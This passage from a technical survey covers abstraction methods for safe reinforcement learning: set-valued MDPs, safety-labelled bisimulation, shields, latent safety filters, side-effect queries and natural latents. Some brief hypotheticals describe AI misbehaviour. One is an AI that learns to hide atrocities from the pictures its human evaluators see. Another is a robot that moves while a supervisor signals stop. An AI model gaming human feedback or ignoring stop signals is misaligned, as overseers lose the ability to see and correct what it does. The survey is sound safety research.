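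A set-valued model avoids this by assigning one probability to a group of cells and letting the adversary choose only within the group. In the example, "one of the two unsafe cells" has probability 0.5, and the risk is again exactly 0.5. In general, if noise region $c$ has probability $P(c)$ and leads to some cell in the group $q_c$, the worst case is

$$\sum_c P(c) \max_{x' \in q_c} \overline{H}(x').$$

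Gracia and Lahijanian prove that set-valued models never give looser bounds than interval models with the same cells and noise regions. In one of their tests, a simulated vehicle with three state variables had to reach a target while avoiding unsafe areas. The state space had 27,001 cells.

| Noise regions | Guaranteed success, interval | Guaranteed success, set-valued | Simulated success, interval | Simulated success, set-valued |
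|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4.8% | 41.1% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| 65 | 24.3% | 60.5% | 87.4% | 91.0% |
| 101 | 47.9% | 70.7% | 88.0% | 90.9% |

With the coarsest noise regions, the interval model could guarantee almost nothing about a controller that usually succeeded. The set-valued model gave far better guarantees, but computing its controller took two to four times as long.

Smaller cells may never close such a gap. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, consider interval models built from the reachable sets of systems that can push nearby states apart. The reachable set of a cell is then larger than the cell and overlaps at least two cells, however small they are, so every lower bound on a transition probability is zero. In their counterexample, about half of the noise takes the system into the goal, but the computed bounds on success remain 0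 and 1 at every resolution. For set-valued models, by contrast, the remaining uncertainty shrinks in proportion to cell size, and the bounds converge to the true optimum.

In the paper's simulation, a thermostat had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued bounds were less than 2 percentage points apart, while the interval bounds had not improved. The convergence proof assumes a known model, bounded noise and a fixed number of steps. The negative result applies only to this way of computing the intervals, and the paper leaves open whether other ways might converge.

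Where a designer draws the boundaries also matters. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with two random timers. The first runs out between times 3 and 4, and the second between 0 and 4. Dividing the second timer's range at 2 gives a highest computed probability of 1/2 that the first timer runs out first. Using different intervals, one of which spans 1 to 3, raises it to 3/4. The paper suggests that refinement should never remove an old boundary, and it conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the error vanishes as the intervals shrink.

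### Bisimulation with safety labels

An abstraction can avoid all false alarms if merged states are the same in every respect that affects safety. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) uses a definition of bisimulation for systems without actions or rewards, in which related states must have the same label and matching transitions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this to systems with actions. Merged states must have the same label, the same available actions and, for each action, the same possible distributions over abstract states.

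If each of these distributions is known exactly, any policy over abstract states produces a given sequence of labels with the same probability from every concrete state that maps to the same abstract state. The proof is Ravindran's induction for homomorphisms, with labels in place of rewards. The abstract model therefore gives the exact probability of breaking any rule about labels over time, such as "never break the vase". Bisimulation defined by reward does not guarantee this, because it can merge a state where the vase is intact with one where it is broken.

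On the grid, with "vase broken" as the only label, the coarsest abstraction of this kind has eight states, as many as the position-only abstraction. Seven give the robot's cell while the vase is intact. The eighth covers every ground state in which the vase is broken, because no later move can change the label. The abstraction doesn't preserve value because it omits the robot's position after the vase breaks. A designer can still use it for safety checks alone and let the agent plan over ground states.

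### Learning from simulated accidents

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, built a safety abstraction while an agent was still exploring. Their method covers the unsafe states found so far with boxes, and every *explored* unsafe state must map to an unsafe abstract state. The boxes may also include some safe states, up to a set rate, which was 5% or 15% in the tests.

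To keep the model small, the method merges neighboring abstract states if they have the same label and, for every action, their chances of moving into the safe and the unsafe region differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This is an approximate form of bisimulation with labels. Because the criterion covers only one step, the method tends to keep detail near known hazards and merge states farther away.

If a statistical test indicates that the agent is breaking its safety limit, the agent pauses exploration. The method computes counterexamples from the abstract model and turns them into small simulations, in which the agent replays recorded steps and is penalized whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The agent then returns to the real environment. The researchers compared this method with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

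| Environment | Ground states | Abstract states | Safety rate, standard | Safety rate, with counterexamples | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 39% |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 50 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 16% |
| HybridGrid | Infinite | 41 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 31% |
| MarsRover | Infinite | 149 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 29% |

Violations fell by about 29% on average, as calculated in the last column. Ji and Filieri report a 40.3% reduction, but based on their safety rates, that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. Rewards were similar or better in three environments and somewhat lower in MarsRover.

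The method doesn't guarantee safety. It treats unexplored states as safe, so the agent has to enter a hazard at least once before the abstraction includes it. It also uses observed frequencies as transition probabilities, with no allowance for the worst case.

### Shields for systems with unknown probabilities

A shield is a filter that restricts a learning agent to actions that keep it within a safety limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build one by using samples to estimate a range for each transition probability in the safety abstraction. The ranges are wide enough that, with a chosen confidence, every range contains its true value. They then compute a worst-case bound on the probability of breaking the safety rule from each abstract state. The shield uses only the abstract state and its own memory, while the agent can use the full ground state.

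The memory holds a risk budget, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. Suppose the budget is 0.05. An action leads with probability at most 0.1 to a state where the worst-case risk is 0.4, and otherwise to states without risk. The action's worst-case risk is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, so the shield allows it. If the upper bound on the probability is 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.08, which exceeds the budget. The agent may then take the action at most 62.5% of the time, provided it has a riskless alternative for the rest.

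Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, every policy the shield allows respects the limit in the real system. They also prove that the best allowed policy comes close to the best safe policy as the ranges narrow. The second result requires each abstract history to correspond to only one ground history. Otherwise the best safe policy might act differently in two situations that share an abstract history, and the shield might be unable to certify that policy.

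The experiments covered two variants each of a streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields kept the agent within the limit wherever they could be built, and rewards rose with more samples. A shield that used point estimates often led to higher rewards but frequently let the agent break the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The evidence is limited, since each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and three random seeds.

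With too few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no robust shield exists, as happened in one Pacman variant. Rare harms make this worse. If an action has caused no harm in 100 samples, a 95% range for the single probability that it causes harm still extends to about 3.6%. No number of samples can bring the top of that range to zero, so the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

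### Costs in caution, size and labeling

Refinement can reduce excess caution, but it adds states. In another test in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian modeled the temperatures of several rooms. Two rooms needed 145 abstract states, three needed 1,729 and four needed 20,737, so each additional room multiplied the number by about 12. At the same resolution, ten rooms would need about 62 billion. Refinement by counterexample slows this growth because it splits states only where alarms arise, but a system with hazards nearly everywhere would still need fine cells across almost all of its state space.

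All of these methods need someone to label the unsafe states, or a sensor that reports an unsafe state when the agent reaches it, and more computation can't replace a missing label. If the grid's designer labels only the broken vase as unsafe, the eight-state abstraction merges "stop" with "go" and is still an exact bisimulation. The computed upper bound on the probability of harm is then zero for a robot that takes the detour while the supervisor is signaling it to stop.

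## Choosing what to keep with safety labels, many tasks and human feedback

A designer who has labeled some states unsafe still needs an abstraction that separates them from the safe ones. On the grid, adding one variable is enough. A learned encoder is harder to direct because nobody writes down what it keeps. The designer can train it on the safety labels, train it on a wide range of tasks, or have people point out what it leaves out.

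### The safe actions a filter must refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues compare encoders by the share of safe actions that a filter has to refuse, instead of by the fiber defect. They start from recorded transitions labeled as safe or hazardous. Two camera images almost never give exactly the same latent state, so the recordings alone would show no mixed fibers. They therefore group similar latent states into clusters and similar actions into bins, and call each cluster-bin pair a cell.

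The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards,

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

To avoid accepting any recorded hazard, any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, including the safe transitions in those cells. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum.

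| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 9 |

The overlap in this example is 0.6, and half of it comes from the single hazard in cell B. A filter that is allowed to miss one hazard in ten could accept cell B, and it would then refuse only 30% of the safe transitions.

Suppose the data for the grid contain every action in every ground state once, except at the goal, for a total of 130 transitions. The robot plans over positions. If the hazard is breaking the vase, 4 of the 126 safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, an overlap of about 3%. If the hazard is moving while the stop signal is on, 52 of the 78 safe transitions do, an overlap of 67%. The abstraction loses both distinctions, but losing the signal restricts the robot far more.

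The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent space. With only one transition per cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so it can only be used to compare encoders at a similar resolution.

### Where the labels enter the training

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block stands in a random place. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. The filter checks one short series of pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects the series. A series is a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterward.

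The first filter read the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second read the latent state of the same kind of model, also trained to predict the labels. The third had its own small encoder, trained only on the labels, alongside the unchanged world model. The researchers calibrated all three to accept about 2% of hazards.

| | Planner's latent state | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
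|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball in most episodes.

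Calibration limits the average miss rate over all hazards, so a filter can meet its 2% target and still miss 15% of the hazards that the block causes. Someone who cares about a particular kind of hazard has to calibrate for it separately.

To check whether the encoders had kept information about the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With the planner's latent state, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

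The small benefit from adding labels to the world model's training is more surprising. In that training, the label loss competes with the loss for predicting the next latent state. The comparison used a single training run with one weight on the labels, so a higher weight might do better.

The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the simulator's full state, which contains the block's exact position. It refused fewer with the safety encoder, although the full state was missing no information. A small classifier probably has trouble predicting collisions from raw coordinates, and the safety encoder had already learned much of this.

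The advantage shrinks as the permitted miss rate rises. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. The evidence comes from one maze and one world model, and the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, which differ from those a planner proposes.

### Naming a hazard after training

Training on safety labels doesn't push an encoder to keep information the labels don't depend on, so a new hazard may require new training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the hazard while the robot is running by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The filter then steers the robot away from latent states that resemble it. For example, a robot arm that sweeps clutter off a table may have to avoid one area today and a different one tomorrow.

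During training, the method treats any image in the dataset as a possible hazard. Similarity between raw latent states often didn't match what people consider similar, so Agrawal and colleagues train another network to map latent states into a space where similarity does match human judgment. They report that the resulting filter performs about as well as filters trained for one fixed hazard.

However, the additional network takes the world model's latent state as input, not the camera image. If the encoder has dropped the block from that state, the network assigns the same hazard to two images that differ only in the block's position.

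### A monitor built on the agent's own values

Safety labels can also be added after the abstraction is chosen. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that predicts safety violations from an agent's action values. It divides these values into buckets of width $d$, so the value of action $a$ in state $s$ falls into bucket $k_a(s) = \lceil Q^*(s,a)/d \rceil$. It merges two states if $k_a(s_1) = k_a(s_2)$ for every action $a$.

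This approximates the condition that merged states have the same optimal action values, using the agent's learned values in place of the true ones. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then uses labeled episodes to learn which abstract states tend to come before a violation.

In 1,000 test episodes per task, the monitor predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole with 11 false alarms, all 132 in Mountain-Car with 2, and 40 of 59 in highway driving with 46. It often gave warning early. In Mountain-Car, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, about three quarters of the episode remained on average when the warning came. The abstraction was also small, reducing 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 in Cart-Pole.

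In all three tasks, a violation also reduces reward. Leaving the track in Cart-Pole ends an episode that gives a reward of 1 per step, crossing the left border in Mountain-Car brings a penalty of 200, and a highway collision brings a penalty of 10 before rescaling. Action values therefore contain information about the danger, and Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the bucket width that gave the best predictions. On the grid, the values are the same whether the stop signal is on or off, so this monitor couldn't predict whether the robot was about to disobey, however narrow the buckets.

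### Abstractions that must work for many tasks

A designer who can't list the harms might hope that a broad enough set of tasks will make the encoder keep nearly everything. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies abstractions that have to work across a distribution of tasks. Its PAC abstractions (for "probably approximately correct") merge two states only if the merger is correct with high probability for a task $M$ drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

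$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr_{M \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ may be merged in } M\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The paper combines this with transitivity, which means that if A may be merged with B, and B with C, then A may be merged with C. Buckets of values have this property, but the tolerance rule in Abel and colleagues' earlier work doesn't, so its groupings depended on the order of the states. Abstractions with both properties preserve near-optimal behavior and speed up learning in simple domains, although the paper also reports cases where abstraction hurts performance. According to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the guarantee covers only tabular problems, where the agent can store a separate entry for each state.

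Suppose the grid robot must be able to drive to any of the eight cells. Each destination gives a different reward function, but none depends on the vase. The earlier proof that an unrewarded feature can always be dropped therefore applies to every task, and the same position-only abstraction preserves value in all eight. It would also preserve value in any number of additional tasks that depended only on position. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* proves that the optimum of its training objective is one abstraction that works as a bisimulation for every training goal, but this doesn't guarantee that the abstraction keeps facts no goal depends on.

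One task such as "bring me the vase" changes this under the exact conditions, because intact and broken vases then lead to different rewards. Under the probabilistic condition, the task must also be common enough. If it makes up 1% of the distribution and $\delta$ is 5%, the abstraction may still merge intact and broken vases. The designer may also not sample the task for training. A sample of 100 tasks misses it with a probability of $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, and a sample of 300 with a probability of about 5%.

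### What broadly competent agents must have learned

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, seems to promise more. Its agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", joined into sequences of up to $n$ steps and into either-or choices. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. The theorem says that its choices then reveal the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

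$$\big|\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-T(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof reads these probabilities off the agent's first move. Suppose that the robot slips and stays where it is in 30% of its attempts to move right from L1. We offer it a choice between two goals:

- Start with action A, then make 100 attempts of which at most $k$ fail.
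- Start with action B, then make 100 attempts of which more than $k$ fail.

The robot can't influence how often it slips, so a competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. It starts with B when $k$ is below about 30 and with A when $k$ is above that. This threshold reveals the probability of a slip.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes don't need to learn a model. For agents with longer goals, they see a safety benefit because an overseer could extract the agent's model and use it to check plans.

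The goals determine whether the extracted model includes the vase. The theorem's goals can refer to any ground state, so it assumes that the agent is good at goals such as "reach L4 with the vase intact". If the goals refer only to positions, we can still apply the theorem to the eight cells, but then it guarantees only a model of how the robot moves.

Even with goals about the vase, two gaps remain. One concerns rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of about 0.0047 for an accident with a probability of 0.001, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible. The agent would have to be competent at goals almost 9,000 steps deep to bring the bound down to half the accident's probability.

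The other gap is that the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible side effects that relative reachability was designed to penalize, such as breaking a vase that nobody can mend. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and its proof has the agent repeat the same action in the same state many times. Once the vase is broken, the agent can't return to the state where it was whole. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and needs fewer goals, but it still assumes that every state remains reachable.

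### Asking which features may change

People can supply distinctions that neither the labels nor the tasks contain. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that asks the user which features of the world it may change. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others, but is unsure about the rest. It treats those as forbidden until the user permits a change.

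In their example, a robot has to reach a switch in an office. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The algorithm first finds the best route as if the robot were allowed to change every unknown feature. It then forbids changes to the features that route changed, finds the next-best route, and repeats this until it finds no new features. The robot never needs to ask about a box or door that none of these routes would change.

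If the user will answer only a few questions, the agent chooses the set $q$ with the smallest maximum regret:

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[\,u(q',c) - u(q,c)\,\big],$$

where $c$ is the set of features the user would allow it to change, $q'$ is another set of questions of the same size, and $u$ is the value of the best permitted plan after the answers. Suppose that a route over the carpet is worth 0.9, a route past the vase that breaks it is worth 0.8, and a route that changes nothing is worth 0.5. If the agent may ask one question and asks about the vase, it loses up to 0.4 in the case where only the carpet was open to change. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 0.3, so the carpet is the better question.

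In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the algorithm found the best set of questions wherever the researchers could check it by exhaustive search, and it took much less time than that search. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang and colleagues study agents that don't yet know any safe plan. Their algorithm for this case tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

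The algorithm is cautious by default, so a forgotten feature does no harm as long as the agent's model contains it. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, including how each action changes each feature. A robot that plans only over positions can't ask about a vase, because its model doesn't include one.

Current language-model agents can name far more features than they can ask about, and they aren't good at choosing among them. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. Important facts were missing from the records and available only from a simulated operator, which was calibrated on the replies of 19 people. Many of these facts were paired with another that sounded just as important but didn't change the best plan. For example, two vehicles had early return times,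 but only one of those times affected the plan.

Excluding one model that asked almost nothing, the models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a first plan that was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, although it planned almost perfectly when given all the facts in advance.

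The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. A real user might well answer that question. After a wrong plan, however, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it.

### Adding a feature when feedback seems inconsistent

An incomplete correction can still help, because a pattern of approvals and refusals may show that the agent's state is missing information. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. A supervisor approves every push door and refuses every pull door. If the robot's state doesn't distinguish the two, this consistent feedback looks random, and the robot may end up doing less on its own than it could.

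*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) uses such apparent randomness to refine the state. The system looks for abstract states where it can't predict the feedback. It then searches the features it could observe but doesn't use, and adds one if it improves predictions by a set amount without making the feedback in other states unpredictable. In the paper's example, a robot gets mixed feedback at closed doors until it takes their size into account. It then finds that people approve all the light doors and none of the heavy ones. Like refinement by counterexample, this method splits states only where they cause problems, but its evidence comes from people.

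On the grid, a supervisor might forbid the robot to enter L3 while the vase is intact and allow it once the vase is broken. The robot then gets conflicting answers for the same abstract state, which the vase's condition explains. To learn this, the robot needs feedback from both situations and a camera that shows the vase. If the vase is intact every time the supervisor answers, the answers never conflict, and the robot learns to stay out of L3 altogether.

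Chance can also produce false explanations. Suppose the robot has ten answers for a state and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features that vary at random. Each feature has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the answers perfectly, so about two of them will. With 20 answers, such a match is very unlikely.

Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a similar signal in 2018 to find blind spots, which are situations where an agent trained in a simulator makes serious mistakes because the simulator left out a feature of the real world. Their method labels states using an expert's demonstrations or corrections. One simulator state can stand for several real ones, so the same state may receive conflicting labels. A statistical model estimates which states are blind spots, and a classifier then predicts others. The method worked better than the baselines in two test domains, and the agent could use the predictions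 to ask for help before making a mistake. Asking for help leaves the abstraction unchanged, so the agent may have to ask every time it returns to such a state.

More efficient queries don't solve this problem either. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method for learning a penalty for side effects from human feedback, such as demonstrations, corrections or critiques. But as in the earlier experiment with the rug, no form of feedback can teach an agent a penalty that depends on a feature missing from its inputs.

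### Letting a language model choose the features

In language-guided abstraction, which Andi Peng and colleagues published in 2024, a person only describes the task. A language model turns the description into a function that hides irrelevant features, and the robot learns from a few demonstrations that show only the remaining features. In simulated robot tasks, the abstractions resembled those people had designed but took much less time to make. They also helped the robot cope with misleading correlations and ambiguous instructions.

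A language model may have learned that people value vases, even if nobody mentions one. But the method uses the model to pick out features that matter for the task, and "drive to the goal" doesn't involve the vase or the stop signal unless the model treats them as obstacles or instructions. A designer could also prompt the model for features that someone might not want the robot to change, and keep those as well, though the answer would still be the model's estimate of what people want.

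### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ mainly in what someone has to know before training or planning starts.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | Recorded examples of the harm | Harms that nobody labeled |
| Many tasks | Tasks whose reward depends on the distinction | Facts that no task, or only a rare one, depends on |
| Questions about features | A model that already contains the features | Features missing from the model |
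| Adding features after feedback | Other observable features to choose from | Harms the supervisor doesn't notice |
| Language-guided abstraction | A task description and a list of features | Facts that seem irrelevant to the task |

Stop signals and pending approvals are easier to handle because the people who build the supervision know about them in advance. They can add the signal to the state directly or label every move made while it was on. Training on many tasks would not reliably achieve the same thing.

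Correcting for unforeseen side effects usually starts with a person noticing something. A refusal that the agent can't predict may reveal a missing feature. The designer can then label examples, and a separate encoder can learn from them without any change to the planner. However, someone usually has to see the damage first, in reality or in a simulator that includes it. That may be acceptable for a broken vase, but the designer has to anticipate any harm that must never happen even once.

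## Whether agents and people would settle on the same abstractions

Labels, tasks and questions all require someone to specify the distinction that the agent should keep. This would matter less if capable agents formed the same concepts as people simply because they model the same world. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, have tried to work out when that would happen.

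### Values in one model, plans in another

An agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to be smaller than the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) concludes that the agent needs high-level models, with objects such as tables and chairs, and that it may need multi-level models, which describe the same world in more or less detail. The agent would mostly use a coarse model and switch to a finer one when necessary. The levels don't match perfectly, so the agent has to translate between them. If they contradict each other, the coarse model may be only approximate, or one model may need revision. Demski and Garrabrant write that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't give a very good account of this.

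They also suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. This makes values fairly robust, since people can replace their theory of atoms and still care about the same vases. It is less clear what should happen when the high-level model itself changes. An agent whose goal refers to something its new model lacks faces what researchers call an ontological crisis.

A person and an agent can therefore have different abstraction functions over the same ground states. The survival test still applies to the distinctions the person cares about, but the person's model may also be wrong.

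In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. People want the stranger to be happy, not just to look happy, but "happy" is defined within their model of the world. The pointers problem is to find what such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. An AI that plans with a person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may not define the things that person values.

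Asking people what they prefer doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of a genocide, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep genocides out of the news. If it asks the person to rank its actions instead, the person has to predict their effects, and some actions may not fit the person's model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from a premodern society.

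### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a goal when an agent replaces its model. The agent has a utility function $U_0$, which gives each state of the old model a number. For each state $j$ of the new model, a map $\tau$ gives the probability that it corresponds to old state $i$. The utility of a new state is then

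$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \tau(i \mid j)\, U_0(i).$$

To find $\tau$, the method also uses a map $\rho$ from old states to new ones, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. It minimizes

$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T_1^a \,\|\, \rho\, T_0^a\, \tau) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \tau\, T_1^a\, \rho) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\tau) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\rho).$$

The matrices $T_0^a$ and $T_1^a$ hold each model's transition probabilities for action $a$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ hold the probabilities of sensor readings. $D$ measures how badly the second matrix approximates the first, and is zero if they are equal. The first term, for example, compares the new model's prediction with one that translates the state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies matrices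 whose sizes don't match.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, and then learns that it has five. The best translation found in ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The right end kept a utility of 1, and every other cell had a utility of 0. This worked because the goal didn't distinguish between the two old middle cells. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have had a utility of about 0.5.

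The corridor's new model is finer than the old one. A coarser new model creates a worse problem. Suppose the old model has two states, "vase intact" with utility 1 and "vase broken" with utility 0, and two actions, "wait" and "drive through". The new model has a single state, and the sensors reveal nothing about the vase. Both old states must map to that single state, so the only unknown is $p$, the probability that it corresponds to "intact". The terms that simulate the new model are zero, and what remains is

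$$\underbrace{-\ln p - \ln(1-p)}_{\text{wait}}\; \underbrace{-\, 2\ln(1-p)}_{\text{drive through}},$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/4$. The carried-over utility is therefore $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$.

The agent ends up in the same state, with the same utility of 0.25, after either action, so it has no reason to wait. If the designer had given the broken vase a utility of −1,000, the merged state would have a utility of −749.75, still the same after either action. The translated utility captures how good the merged state is on average, but not that one of the two old states is better than the other.

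The average is also hard to interpret. It is 1/4 because only one of the four combinations of old state and action leads to an intact vase, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the vase is to be intact. Adding a second action that breaks the vase would reduce $p$ to 1/6 without changing anything about the vase.

The mismatch that remains after the minimization, about 2.25 here, shows that the two models differ but not whether the loss matters. It would be just as large if the old states had been "dust undisturbed" and "dust disturbed". A more useful check is to translate each state that people care about into the new model and back. In the corridor, each old cell returned to itself with probability at least 0.85, while the intact vase returns as intact with probability only 0.25.

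De Blanc intended the method as a starting point and describes it as ad hoc and too slow for large models, but a faster method would still lose the information about the vase.

### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if the new model were sure to contain the old distinction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is so. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

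1. Mediation: given the latent variable $\Lambda$, the parts are independent. Everything that one part reveals about the other goes through $\Lambda$.
2. Redundancy: each part alone determines $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is at most a small number of bits for each part.

A variable that meets both conditions, such as the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, is a natural latent. The temperature can be estimated from any sizable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent.

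Their main theorem is that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. The exact case has a short proof. Let $\Lambda'$ be the redundant variable, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given the mediator $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must both be constant. So for each value of $\Lambda$ there is only one possible value of $\Lambda'$.

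If $\Lambda$ is the agent's latent variable and $\Lambda'$ is a person's concept, the theorem implies that the concept is a function of the agent's abstract state. The concept therefore passes the survival test, even if nobody labeled it or trained the agent to keep it.

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 11. The majority result in either batch identifies the kind of coin with an error rate of about 0.03%, and the batches are independent given the kind. So if an agent's latent variable fully explains why the batches resemble each other, it must track the kind of coin, or something that determines it, whatever form the agent's model takes.

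It need not track whether the fourth flip came up heads. Once we know the kind of coin, that flip doesn't help us predict the second batch, and seeing the second batch still leaves us with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip, out of a possible 1.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and two batches of 1,000 flips. The redundant variable is the majority result of the first batch. The second batch determines it to within 0.058 bits on average, and most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. For two parts, the approximate theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits here.

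They also prove a converse. Suppose that both agents' latent variables mediate between the parts. Then one agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other uses, only if its own variable is a natural latent. The other agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, since each trivially mediates. The guarantee therefore requires that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine the first agent's variable, which makes that variable redundant by definition.

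### Which safety distinctions would qualify

The fact that a vase is broken largely satisfies the redundancy condition, because if a camera keeps the vase in view, every later image shows the damage. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever part of a state persists while the rest gets scrambled, and damage that nobody repairs persists in this way. An agent would have to track the damage to fully explain how earlier images relate to later ones.

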